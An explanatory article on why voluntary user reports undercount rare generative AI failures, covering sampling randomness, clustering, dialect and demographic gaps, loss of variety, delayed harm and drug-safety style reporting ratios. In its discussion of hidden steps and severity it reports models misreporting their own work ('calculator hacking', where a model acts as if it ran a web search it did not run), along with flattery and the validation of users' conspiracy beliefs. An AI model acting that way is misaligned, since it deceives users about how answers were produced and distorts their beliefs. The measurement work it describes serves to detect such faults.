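# Why User Reports Miss Some Generative AI Failures, and How Low-Frequency Problems Are Measured

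## What is a low-frequency behavioural problem?

A low-frequency behavioural problem is a fault in what a released AI model writes or does that appears in only a small share of its responses. For example, a chatbot might occasionally insert a Thai greeting into an English answer, or do a sum and present it as a web search. Unlike an outage, the fault leaves the service running and most answers unaffected.

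Generative AI models produce text, code or images in response to a request, called a prompt. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that by July 2025, 700 million users were sending ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, 18 billion messages a week. At that volume, a fault in one response per million would occur about 18,000 times a week. Tests before release are much smaller. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, contrasts evaluations on thousands of examples with a deployed model that might process billions of queries every day.

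Production traffic is the real conversations and tasks that a released model handles, as opposed to test prompts. The prevalence of a behaviour is the share of some stated unit (responses, conversations or users) in which it occurs. A user report is any signal that a user chooses to send about a response, such as a forum complaint, a bug report or a thumbs-down click. Because reports are voluntary, their number can change while the prevalence stays the same.

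### Why a retry may not bring the fault back

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Two identical prompts can therefore get different responses. Suppose a certain prompt triggers a fault 5% of the time. A user who gets the fault and tries again has a 95% chance of a good answer, and ten retries will all be free of the fault about 60% of the time. The user may well decide that the first response was a fluke. An engineer who pastes the reported prompt into the same model will probably see nothing wrong either. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, gives this variability as one reason to keep measuring a system after its release.

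A model can give different answers to the same prompt even with the randomness turned off. At a setting called temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt should give the same text every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which an openly available model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. The next words gave Feynman's birthplace, as "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other 8.

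The researchers traced the difference to server load. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which can change the model's choice when two tokens are almost tied. When the researchers rewrote the routines to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers matched. On an ordinary service, then, the response to a prompt depends partly on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Users can't see that number, so they can't include it in a bug report.

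Both birthplaces are correct, so the Feynman test shows variation but not failure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured failure by asking 18 recent models 544 questions that are easy for people, six times each. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% correctly on a single try. The questions came in families of four close variants, and the same model's score fell to 92.4% when it had to get all four variants right on four tries each. Averaged over the models, roughly half of the shortfall on this stricter test came from questions that a model missed on all six tries. The other half came from questions that it sometimes got right, where a retry can hide the failure.

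Rewording a prompt can also hide a fault. For each of the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had just one variant that the model ever got wrong, and it answered the other three correctly every time. A user who tidies up a prompt before reporting it may therefore remove the wording that triggers the failure. The researchers kept only questions that some model had already failed, so their error rates don't show how often models fail in ordinary use.

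### A share of what?

A prevalence of 0.1% means little unless the reader knows whether it is a share of messages, users or something else. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.03% of messages and 0.15% of weekly users. The share of users is higher because one qualifying message in a week is enough to count its sender. The same arithmetic applies to faulty responses, although these figures are estimates of users' states of mind.

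OpenAI's third pair of figures is harder to compare because the two use different criteria. The company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. It also cautioned that small differences in measurement can change such low figures considerably, partly because an automated grader's false alarms may outnumber the true cases.

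Some behaviours are barely present in any single response. OpenAI has noted that signals of self-harm and harm to others can be subtle and spread across many messages. A grader that reads one response at a time could pass every response and miss a problem that is only clear from the whole conversation.

A rate also depends on the traffic it was measured on. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give rates per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one response from the model. Their data come from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and exclude business accounts, the Codex coding tool, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. A fault that occurs mostly when someone uploads a spreadsheet could therefore be common in actual use but nearly absent from those figures.

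Even a well-defined average can mislead if the rate differs a lot between slices, meaning parts of the traffic that share some feature. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) graded 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to distort a user's beliefs or replace the user's value judgements and decisions with the AI's. They found a moderate or severe level in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. Software made up around 40% of the traffic, which pulled the overall average down.

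### From responses to people

Take a fault that strikes 1 response in 10,000, and 100 million users who each receive 20 responses a week. If every response carries the same independent risk *p*, the chance that a user who receives *n* responses meets the fault at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − 0.9999²⁰ ≈ 0.002.

About 0.2% of users, or 200,000 people, encounter the fault in a given week. How many people encounter it depends not only on the number of users but also on the length of time and how heavily they use the system. Over a year of such weeks, the share grows to almost 10%. Someone who receives 500 responses a week has nearly a 5% chance of encountering the fault each week.

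This reasoning depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which often fails. In the table, the total stays at 200,000 faulty responses a week, but they are confined to smaller and smaller groups of users.

| Users exposed to the fault | Rate among their responses | Users who meet it in a week | Faults per affected user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | about 200,000 | 1.0 |
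| 1 million | 1 in 100 | about 182,000 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | about 88,000 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | every response | 10,000 | 20 |

Mild clustering hardly changes how many people the fault affects. Confining it to one user in a hundred cuts that number by only 9%, since most of those affected still meet the fault just once. Strong clustering cuts it by a factor of twenty and also changes what the affected people experience. Almost everyone affected in the top row gets one odd answer among twenty, while an affected user in the bottom row has a plainly broken service.

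OpenAI's figures can be used to estimate roughly how much messages with signs of psychosis or mania cluster among users. The ChatGPT totals for July 2025 work out to about 26 messages per user per week. If the 0.01% of messages with these signs were spread at random, about 0.26% of users would send at least one in a week. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% did, which implies three or four such messages for each of those users. That is a rough estimate because the inputs are heavily rounded and come from different months, but some clustering seems clear.

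That phenomenon clusters because of who the users are, but faults in responses can also cluster for other reasons, such as the length of a conversation. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken in very long ones. People who talk to a chatbot for hours therefore bear a disproportionate share of that risk.

### Severe, slight, or widely met

Some low-frequency problems matter because each instance may do serious harm. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude confirmed that a user was the target of an organised conspiracy and treated ordinary technical glitches as proof. They rated the potential for such "reality distortion" as severe in 0.076% of conversations. They calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these a day. This rating describes how a conversation could distort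 a user's beliefs, and transcripts seldom show whether it did.

Much rarer failures are possible. Williams and colleagues describe a hypothetical catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a test on a million conversations would probably miss. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of that test method at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

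Other problems do little harm each time but matter because they are widespread. OpenAI found that some of its models used a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if they had run a search, which it called calculator hacking. The answer may be correct, so the main harm is that the user is misled about where it came from. This happened in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns, or about 1 in 2,800, in GPT-5.4's production traffic. The mild end of Sharma and colleagues' scale also includes small harms, such as the assistant flattering the user or leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the milder forms of disempowerment potential occurred in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. Measuring prevalence can't settle whether thousands of small distortions do more harm than one grave one, because that is a judgement about values.

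In a third group, each instance may do moderate harm and the rate per response may be low, but a large share of users encounter the problem because they use the product so heavily. The clearest documented case is in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which covers August and September 2025. From August 5, a routing error sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose, which made the responses worse. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. However, about 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

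By the formula above, a user facing a steady 0.8% rate needs only about 45 independent requests to have a 30% chance of encountering the fault, and a programmer can send that many in a day. In practice, the rate changed over the month, and the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to a wrong server, the follow-ups tended to go there too. As a result, the fault affected many users once and a smaller number repeatedly.

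### Noticing, estimating, tracking and explaining

A company can notice a problem from one clear example, even an atypical one. The example can come from anywhere, such as an angry post with a screenshot, as long as someone at the company reads it and recognises a fault of the model.

Estimating the rate is much harder, because it requires a count of failures, a count of all the responses checked for them, and a sample that resembles the traffic being studied. User reports give an imperfect count of failures and no count of responses. Rarer behaviours need larger samples, and for the rarest the sample needed is too large to be practical.

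A method can detect a problem but misestimate how often it occurs, as happened with calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues had newer models respond to the openings of past conversations, then graded the responses. They concluded in retrospect that this method would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. But when they used the same method to forecast its rate in GPT-5.4, they got 1.7 per 100,000 turns, about a twentieth of the true rate.

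Detecting a change in the rate can be easier than measuring the rate itself. A grader that misses half of all cases will still detect a doubling if it keeps missing half. But the comparison becomes unreliable if the measurement method or the group of people measured changes. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations on which users had chosen to give feedback. They could not tell whether the model had changed, users had come to trust it more or less, or different people were sending feedback.

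To find the cause of a fault, engineers usually have to reproduce it on demand or compare two situations that differ in only one respect. Sampled output makes both harder. Another bug in Anthropic's postmortem was in the software that translates the model's calculations into instructions for the chip. The bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. Whether this happened depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran just before and after, and whether debugging tools were on, so turning on those tools could make the bug disappear.

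## Why do users fail to notice some failures?

Some faults are obvious because they appear on the screen and the user already knows what a normal answer looks like. Anyone who reads English can see that a Thai greeting doesn't belong in the middle of an English answer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that users and staff also noticed ChatGPT mentioning goblins more often, although a single mention could be harmless.

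Other failures give the user much less evidence that something is wrong. The five kinds below differ in what evidence would expose them and who has it. One response can involve several kinds.

### The user cannot check the answer

People often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, so a fluent wrong answer looks to them just like a right one. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) lists some well-publicised examples of wrong answers. New York City's chatbot told business owners they could take a cut of their employees' tips, which was false. Tax-preparation chatbots from TurboTax and H&R Block gave wrong answers to simple questions about filing status. A business owner who knew the law on tips would have spotted the first mistake, but would have had little reason to ask.

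Asking again is only a partial check. As *Humanity's First Exam* found, models get some questions wrong on every try.

People can detect this kind of failure by comparing the model's answer with something more reliable, such as the statute, a calculator or an expert's judgement. A journalist or lawyer who has the reference can do this without special access to the model. The company can do it too, but many of the questions in its production traffic have no reference answer. A sum is easy to check, but a clinician has to spend time reviewing medical advice.

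### Hidden steps

A user may be able to check an answer but not how the model got it. An assistant may search the web, run code or open files before responding, and the user often sees only a brief description of that work. If the model describes a search it never ran and the answer happens to be correct, the user sees nothing wrong. Calculator hacking was a failure of this kind. Anthropic's routing error was hard to notice for a similar reason, because a response doesn't show which server produced it.

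An investigator can compare what the response claims with the log of what the system did, but the company normally holds that log. Williams and colleagues used a GPT-5 model to grade responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including deceiving the user about tool use. Outsiders can make this comparison only where they control the tools. For example, a developer who connects a model to a database can check the database's records and find that a query the model claimed to have run never arrived.

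### Unequal treatment

Users see only the answers they receive, not the ones other people would have received. A chatbot could give worse help to people with certain names, or to people who write in a certain way, and none of them would have reason to suspect it. Researchers look for such differences with matched prompts. They send two versions of a request that differ only in one feature, such as the user's name, and compare the responses.

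*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an early large study of this kind from OpenAI, examined how users' names affect chatbot responses. ChatGPT could store names, and at the time it had the user's name in about 15% of chats. The researchers collected 1.1 million English prompts from paying ChatGPT users, covering 66 common tasks and a random sample of chats. Six models then answered as if the user had, for example, a typically female or a typically male name. GPT-4o, one of the six, also judged whether the difference between two responses amounted to a harmful stereotype.

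Because responses vary by chance, a single pair is weak evidence of stereotyping. One prompt asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If a model picks each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name, then in a quarter of random pairs the woman will get education projects and the man engineering projects, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter, the reverse will happen. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes, which gives zero in this example.

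On random chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model. It was highest on open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% on story-writing, while the others stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant difference in answer quality between the groups. They noted that name-based biases could reinforce stereotypes in aggregate even if "undetected by any single user".

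These results depend on GPT-4o's ratings. In early trials the researchers gave it the group for each response, and it labelled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, so they hid the groups. Its ratings for gender then had a correlation of 0.86 with human ratings, but only 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and White names. The study also varied only the name, so it could not detect differences caused by how people write.

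In 2025, Harvey and colleagues tested how Rufus, Amazon's widely used shopping chatbot, handles different English dialects. They took questions that Amazon had published as examples for Rufus and used rule-based software to put them into five other English dialects, with and without typing errors. They then entered all 720 prompts by hand in the Amazon app. When a question about a particular product contained the verb "is", as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus got it wrong in 6 of 108 cases. Without the verb ("This jacket machine washable?"), it failed in 25 of 36 cases and searched for other products instead. Leaving out the verb is a regular feature of African American English and Singaporean English.

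A shopper can see that a list of other jackets doesn't answer the question, but not that adding one word would have fixed the response, or that people who write differently seldom have the problem. Retrying wouldn't help, because Rufus consistently gave the same response to the same prompt. The paper cautions that software wrote the dialect versions, so the result is evidence about text in those dialects and not directly about the people who speak them.

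*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found a similar pattern among real speakers in the United States who worked with an AI agent on retail tasks. Among those aged 35 to 54, the agent succeeded almost 12 percentage points less often for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. The gap was 19 points among those aged 55 and over. Across all ages, a dialect gap remained after controlling for education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

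Non-native speakers may face a smaller but more general disadvantage. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real users' Chinese prompts into English at different levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). A prompt that scored one point higher on a four-point scale for a feature such as vocabulary or spelling got a response rated 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale. For comparison, responses from a model ten times larger were rated about 0.21 points better. Some of the difference between prompts may reflect meaning lost in translation, since human checkers gave the translations an average of only 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the original intent. The models rarely copied spelling mistakes into their responses, but they tended to match a prompt's weaker organisation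 and vocabulary. People who ask for help because their English is limited are less likely to notice these weaknesses.

Differences between languages and cultures can be much larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the US and 12% of those about Ethiopia. Many Ethiopian users would recognise the wrong answers about their own country, but they would not see how well the same models answer questions about the US.

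*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reported that signs of race, gender and age in a user's writing consistently influenced answers about medicine, law, politics, benefits and salaries. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) measured the size of such effects by adding questions from these five areas to the end of real conversations, grouped by what users had said about themselves. They used three open-weight models and 50 questions per area.

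Where the gaps were statistically significant, the two most different groups were on average only 0.75 to 2.5 percentage points apart, depending on the area, and never more than 4.9. Recommended salaries differed by about $360 on average. But individual conversations could differ by as much as 50 points, or by $20,000 in recommended salary. What users had been talking about predicted the advice better than their group did. Two users who compared answers might therefore find a large difference that had little to do with their groups.

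Results for one signal of a user's identity may not hold for another, as the title of a 2026 paper states: *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. Results also depend on which outcome is measured. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) describes a test of career advice in which two models were equally willing to help every group, but tone and hedging varied with the user's stated identity, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed these differences.

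### A three-point gap

Suppose group A gets good answers 90% of the time and group B gets them 87% of the time. Someone in group B who receives 100 answers can expect 13 poor ones, compared with 10 for someone in group A. But chance typically moves either count by about three, so 13 poor answers would be unremarkable in either group.

Comparing experiences with a friend hardly helps. If one person from each group counted the poor answers among 100 they had received, then about 29% of the time the person from group B would count no more than the other person. This figure also assumes that both friends ask equally hard questions and recognise every poor answer.

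Now suppose that a researcher writes 2,000 prompts, sends each in an A version and a B version, and has someone grade all 4,000 responses. The results might look like this:

| | B version: good answer | B version: poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| **A version: good answer** | 1,690 | 110 |
| **A version: poor answer** | 50 | 150 |

The A versions got 1,800 good answers (90%) and the B versions got 1,740 (87%). In 160 pairs, only one version got a good answer, and in 110 of those it was the A version. If the chatbot treated both versions equally, that number would be about 80, give or take 6. A split as uneven as the one observed would arise by chance only a few times in a million.

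Matching makes the estimate more precise because both groups get the same mix of easy and hard questions. In this example, the estimated gap is 3 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points. With 2,000 unrelated prompts for each group, the margin would be about 2 points.

If group B has a million users who each receive 20 responses a week, the three-point gap means 600,000 extra poor answers every week. The company can run the test on real prompts, as OpenAI did with names. Outsiders who can send prompts to the chatbot can also run it, as the Rufus audit showed, but they have to find or write realistic prompts. Comparing the two groups' real conversations would be less reliable, because the groups may ask about different things and the company may not know which group each user belongs to.

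### Many users, similar ideas

If most students in a class ask an AI model for a metaphor about time and get "time is a river," the repetition is a problem, but a student who sees only their own answer has no reason to complain.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of repetition by asking models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, with results for 25 models in the main paper. They converted each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and scored how close the lists were, with 1 for identical texts. The average similarity between one model's responses to the same question exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the Qwen model produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Users who switch to another chatbot may therefore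 not get much variety.

The size of the effect is in dispute. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that any two answers to the same question share a topic and often a style, which raises their similarity score. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' original data, pairs of answers to the same question scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess repetition remains. But Jiang and colleagues did not collect human answers to the same questions, so their scores can't show how much more repetitive the models are than people.

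Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the test on time metaphors with 15 newer models, this time labelling what each response compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 responses. If two students each received one of those responses at random, both would get a river about 65% of the time (0.805²). Time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried.

Other studies do include people. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added two to eight times as much variety to the whole collection as GPT-4 essays did. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), Dong and Yakura asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. Some worked alone, some first saw five suggestions from GPT-4o, and some wrote their own metaphor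 and then got help explaining it.

A separate panel of 351 people, who did not know which metaphors had involved AI, scored those written with AI suggestions 3 to 4 points higher out of 100 for aptness and explanation. An individual writer would have seen only this improvement, but the metaphors written with suggestions were also more alike than those in the other two groups. Among native English speakers, the average similarity of a metaphor to the rest of its group was 0.46 with suggestions, compared with 0.42 without AI. When people supplied the metaphor themselves, the ideas stayed about as varied as without AI, although the explanations became more similar in style.

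The loss of variety also depends on how many people use the tool. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, define the diversity of a collection as the average difference between two pieces drawn at random. If a share *x* of people use the AI, that is

*D*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)² *D*ₕₕ + 2*x*(1 − *x*) *D*ₕₐ + *x*² *D*ₐₐ.

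The three *D* terms on the right are the average differences between two unaided pieces, between an unaided and an AI-assisted piece, and between two AI-assisted pieces. Pairs of two AI-assisted pieces make up only 1% of all pairs when 10% of people use the tool, but 64% when 80% use it. A small trial can therefore miss much of a loss of variety that appears once nearly everyone has the tool.

Nguyen and colleagues estimated these terms from short stories and scientific hypotheses that people wrote with and without AI, then calculated the effect of wider AI use. In general, quality rose and diversity fell. Diversity fell fastest when people copied the AI's text. But when the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the final version, the hypotheses were more varied than those from people working alone. This seems at odds with Dong and Yakura's result, possibly because their participants saw finished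 metaphors that they could submit unchanged.

To find this similarity, someone has to look at many responses to the same or similar requests, preferably alongside human work on the same task. The company has the most responses, and outside researchers can generate their own. A teacher who marks thirty essays on one question may also notice the similarity long before the students do.

### Delayed harm

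Some failures cause harm after the conversation has ended. A business owner who follows bad advice about tips may find out only when an employee complains, and a taxpayer who chose the wrong filing status may find out from the tax office. One test question that Neplenbroek and colleagues used came from someone who had slept badly for several days and wondered whether to treat the problem at home instead of seeing a doctor. Advice to stay at home might sound sensible but delay treatment for a serious illness. By the time the illness is obvious, the patient may have forgotten the chatbot or see no connection.

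The harm may also be a gradual change in the user. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which people's creative work remained more alike even after they lost access to AI help. People are unlikely to report a fault in a tool they have stopped using.

To detect such effects, researchers need to follow people over time and compare those who received different responses, ideally assigned at random. Without random assignment, the comparison can be misleading because, for example, people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms may already be sicker, or further from a doctor, than people who don't.

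The company usually has the record of the conversation, while a clinic, tax office, school or employer has the record of the outcome. The user may be the only person who knows about both. If a patient seeks care late, clinic staff cannot tell that a chatbot advised waiting unless the patient mentions it, and the company will not learn about the illness unless the patient returns to the chat or joins a follow-up study.

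## How well do reports and ratings reflect the harm done?

Before a failure becomes a user report, the user has to notice that something is wrong, blame the model for it (and not, say, their own wording), and take the trouble to tell the company. The expected number of reports is therefore

reports = conversations × failure rate × chance of noticing × chance of blaming the model × chance of reporting,

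where each chance applies only to the cases that got through the step before. A company knows how many conversations it served and how many reports it received. It rarely knows the other four numbers, and very different values can produce the same count. Here are two invented faults in a service with 100 million conversations:

| | Obvious fault | Hidden fault |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
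| Failures | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance of noticing | 50% | 2% |
| Chance of blaming the model | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of reporting | 40% | 5% |
| Share of failures reported | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Reports | 100 | 100 |

A team that ranks problems by number of reports would give these two faults the same priority, although the hidden one occurs a thousand times as often. Reading 1,000 randomly chosen conversations would reveal the difference, because about ten would contain the hidden fault and almost certainly none would contain the obvious one. Waiting for more reports wouldn't help, because both counts would keep growing at the same pace.

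Changes in the number of reports over time are just as ambiguous. If users learn to recognise the hidden fault from a news story, and their chance of noticing it rises from 2% to 10%, the company will get 500 reports instead of 100 even though the model hasn't changed.

Reports can also give the wrong idea of how severe a fault usually is. Suppose 99% of cases are mild and users report one in 100,000 of them, while 1% are severe and users report one in 100. About 91% of the reports will then describe severe cases, and an engineer who reads only the reports will think the fault is nearly always severe.

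### Who presses the button?

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons make feedback easy, but the conversations people rate are not typical. Sharma and colleagues analysed 563,612 Claude conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up in 79.8% of them, so complaints were a minority even among people who chose to respond. The researchers sampled roughly the same number of ratings from each full month and do not report what share of all conversations users rate, so the last step of the chain can't be calculated from their data.

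Their figures do show that rated conversations differ in subject from ordinary ones. The researchers used a quick filter to remove conversations with no obvious bearing on a user's beliefs, values or personal decisions, such as routine debugging. It kept 7.35% of a random sample of ordinary traffic, but 21.6% of a sample of rated conversations. The two samples cover different periods, but the nearly threefold gap suggests that people are much more likely to rate a personal conversation than a technical one.

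That is a little surprising, since pressing either button shares the full text of the conversation with Anthropic, as the company explains in its summary of the study. This must put off some people who have just discussed a divorce. Anthropic also expects people to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad, which would leave out the many small faults in between.

### Drug side effects

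Medicine has had this problem for much longer. Regulators collect voluntary reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients, and researchers can sometimes compare these reports with a separate count of cases. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review by Hazell and colleagues that estimated under-reporting at about 94%. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites a similar estimate from 2006, that 5% to 10% of reactions are reported.

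Doctors don't always report even the worst reactions. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction in which the skin blisters and peels away. In Canada, the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes over six years. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 cases of severe skin reactions. Estimating cases from reports would mean multiplying by 25 in the Canadian data and by 1.4 in the Australian data. A multiplier borrowed from another setting could be badly wrong, even for reactions of similar severity.

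Researchers can measure what share of a particular product's problems users report. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) did this for a glaucoma medicine and a brand of artificial tears. It compared the number of voluntary reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the number of reactions per 10,000 daily doses in a study that actively looked for them. An AI company could estimate the share for one type of fault by dividing user reports of it per million conversations by its occurrences per million in a random sample. The result would apply only to that fault, and only until users' habits changed.

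Drug reports also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to the drug. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, which covers 20,854 German reports, lists several such influences, including media attention, changes in the law and the novelty of a drug. It concludes that their separate contributions can't be determined. The growth in reports to the European database, for example, seems to come mainly from patients and other non-professionals reporting non-serious reactions after the rules changed in 2012. A redesigned feedback button could have a similar effect on reports about a chatbot.

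### The reporting odds ratio

Drug-safety researchers have a partial remedy, the reporting odds ratio, which compares the mix of reports instead of their number. Analysts can apply it to AI models by treating each model as a drug and each kind of fault as a side effect.

Suppose an old model makes up 10,000 web searches and a new one makes up 30,000, while each also commits 100,000 other faults. Users of the old model report 1 in 1,000 of the made-up searches and 1 in 100 of the other faults. Users of the new model are paying closer attention after its launch, so they report both kinds twice as often. The company sees only these reports:

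| | Made-up searches | Other faults |
|---|---|---|
| **New model** | *a* = 60 | *b* = 2,000 |
| **Old model** | *c* = 10 | *d* = 1,000 |

The reporting odds ratio is

ROR = (*a*/*b*) ÷ (*c*/*d*) = *ad*/*bc* = (60 × 1,000) ÷ (2,000 × 10) = 3.

Reports of made-up searches rose sixfold, but the ratio gives the true threefold increase. The ratio is imprecise with so few reports, and its 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 5.9. The limits of this interval are usually calculated by dividing and multiplying the ratio by exp(1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)).

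To see why the bias cancels, write each cell as a true count times a reporting chance *r*. Then

ROR = true odds ratio × (*rₐ r_d*) ÷ (*r_b r_c*).

The last part equals 1 if the chance that users report a fault is the product of one number for the model and one for the kind of fault. Users can therefore report all of the new model's faults more often, by the same factor, and report made-up searches less often than other faults, and the last part will still equal 1. It will differ from 1 if they report made-up searches by the new model more or less often than those two tendencies predict.

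Publicity can cause this. If a screenshot of the new model inventing a search goes viral and users become four times as likely to report that fault in that model, *a* rises to 240 and the ratio to 12. If the new model instead describes its invented searches more convincingly, so that half as many users notice, the ratio falls to 1.5. The ratio also depends on how many other faults are reported. If reporting rates had stayed the same but the new model had half as many other faults, the ratio would have been 6, although the model invented no more searches than before.

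Even when the conditions hold, the ratio does not measure how common a fault is. It would still be 3 if every fault were ten times as common. It also cannot be used for a fault that nobody recognises, because nobody reports it.

### Conversations that users liked

All of this treats a report as a complaint. But a user can also approve of a response that does them harm, and then the feedback points the wrong way. Sharma and colleagues looked for this in the study whose prevalence figures appeared earlier, *Who's in Charge?*

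In Anthropic's research on disempowerment, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Anthropic's summary gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might give them a false idea of which other jobs would suit them (reality distortion). It might lead them to put pay and titles ahead of the creative work they care about (value judgement distortion). Or it might draft a cover letter that leaves out what motivates them, which they send unchanged (action distortion).

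The researchers mostly graded the *potential* for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgement distortion, the potential is moderate if, for example, a user asks the AI "tell me if I'm a good person", and severe if the user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI.

The grading had two stages. The researchers took 1,499,397 random conversations from one week in December 2025 and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, apply the filter described above. That left 110,233 conversations, which the larger Claude Opus 4.5 graded in detail. It also looked for signs of vulnerability, emotional attachment, dependence and deference to the AI as an authority. The researchers then used Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving analysis tool, to summarise common patterns. The approximate rates in Anthropic's summary are:

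| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rate of severe reality distortion is the 0.076% given earlier. Action distortion is the most common kind at the mild and moderate levels but the rarest at the severe level, so which kind is the bigger problem depends on the severity level considered. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user, and distortion potential was more common in those conversations.

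These rates are rough. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, the first filter discarded about 12% of those that Opus would have graded moderate or severe on at least one scale. The researchers compared Opus with a human labeller on 50 conversations, each graded on seven scales. Opus gave the same grade 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. But the researchers had deliberately included many severe cases, so the test doesn't measure how often Opus raises false alarms in ordinary traffic, where severe cases are very rare.

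The researchers then ran the same analysis on the conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than the average of about 80%, for all three kinds of distortion and consistently across subjects. A company that looked for such conversations among the thumbs-down ratings would therefore find fewer than if it picked the same number of rated conversations at random.

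Part of the difference could be due to timing. Overall approval of Claude rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and flagged conversations became more common over the same period. If the share of flagged conversations had tripled steadily, timing alone would have put their approval about one point above average. The comparison also can't show how the same users would have rated a more balanced response. Still, the flagged conversations didn't get the lower ratings that would be expected if people had found them objectionable.

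### After the user has acted

Some of the rated conversations contained signs that the user had already accepted or acted on what Claude said. Approval was well below average in conversations with signs of actual action distortion or actual value judgement distortion, but it stayed above average in those with signs of actual reality distortion.

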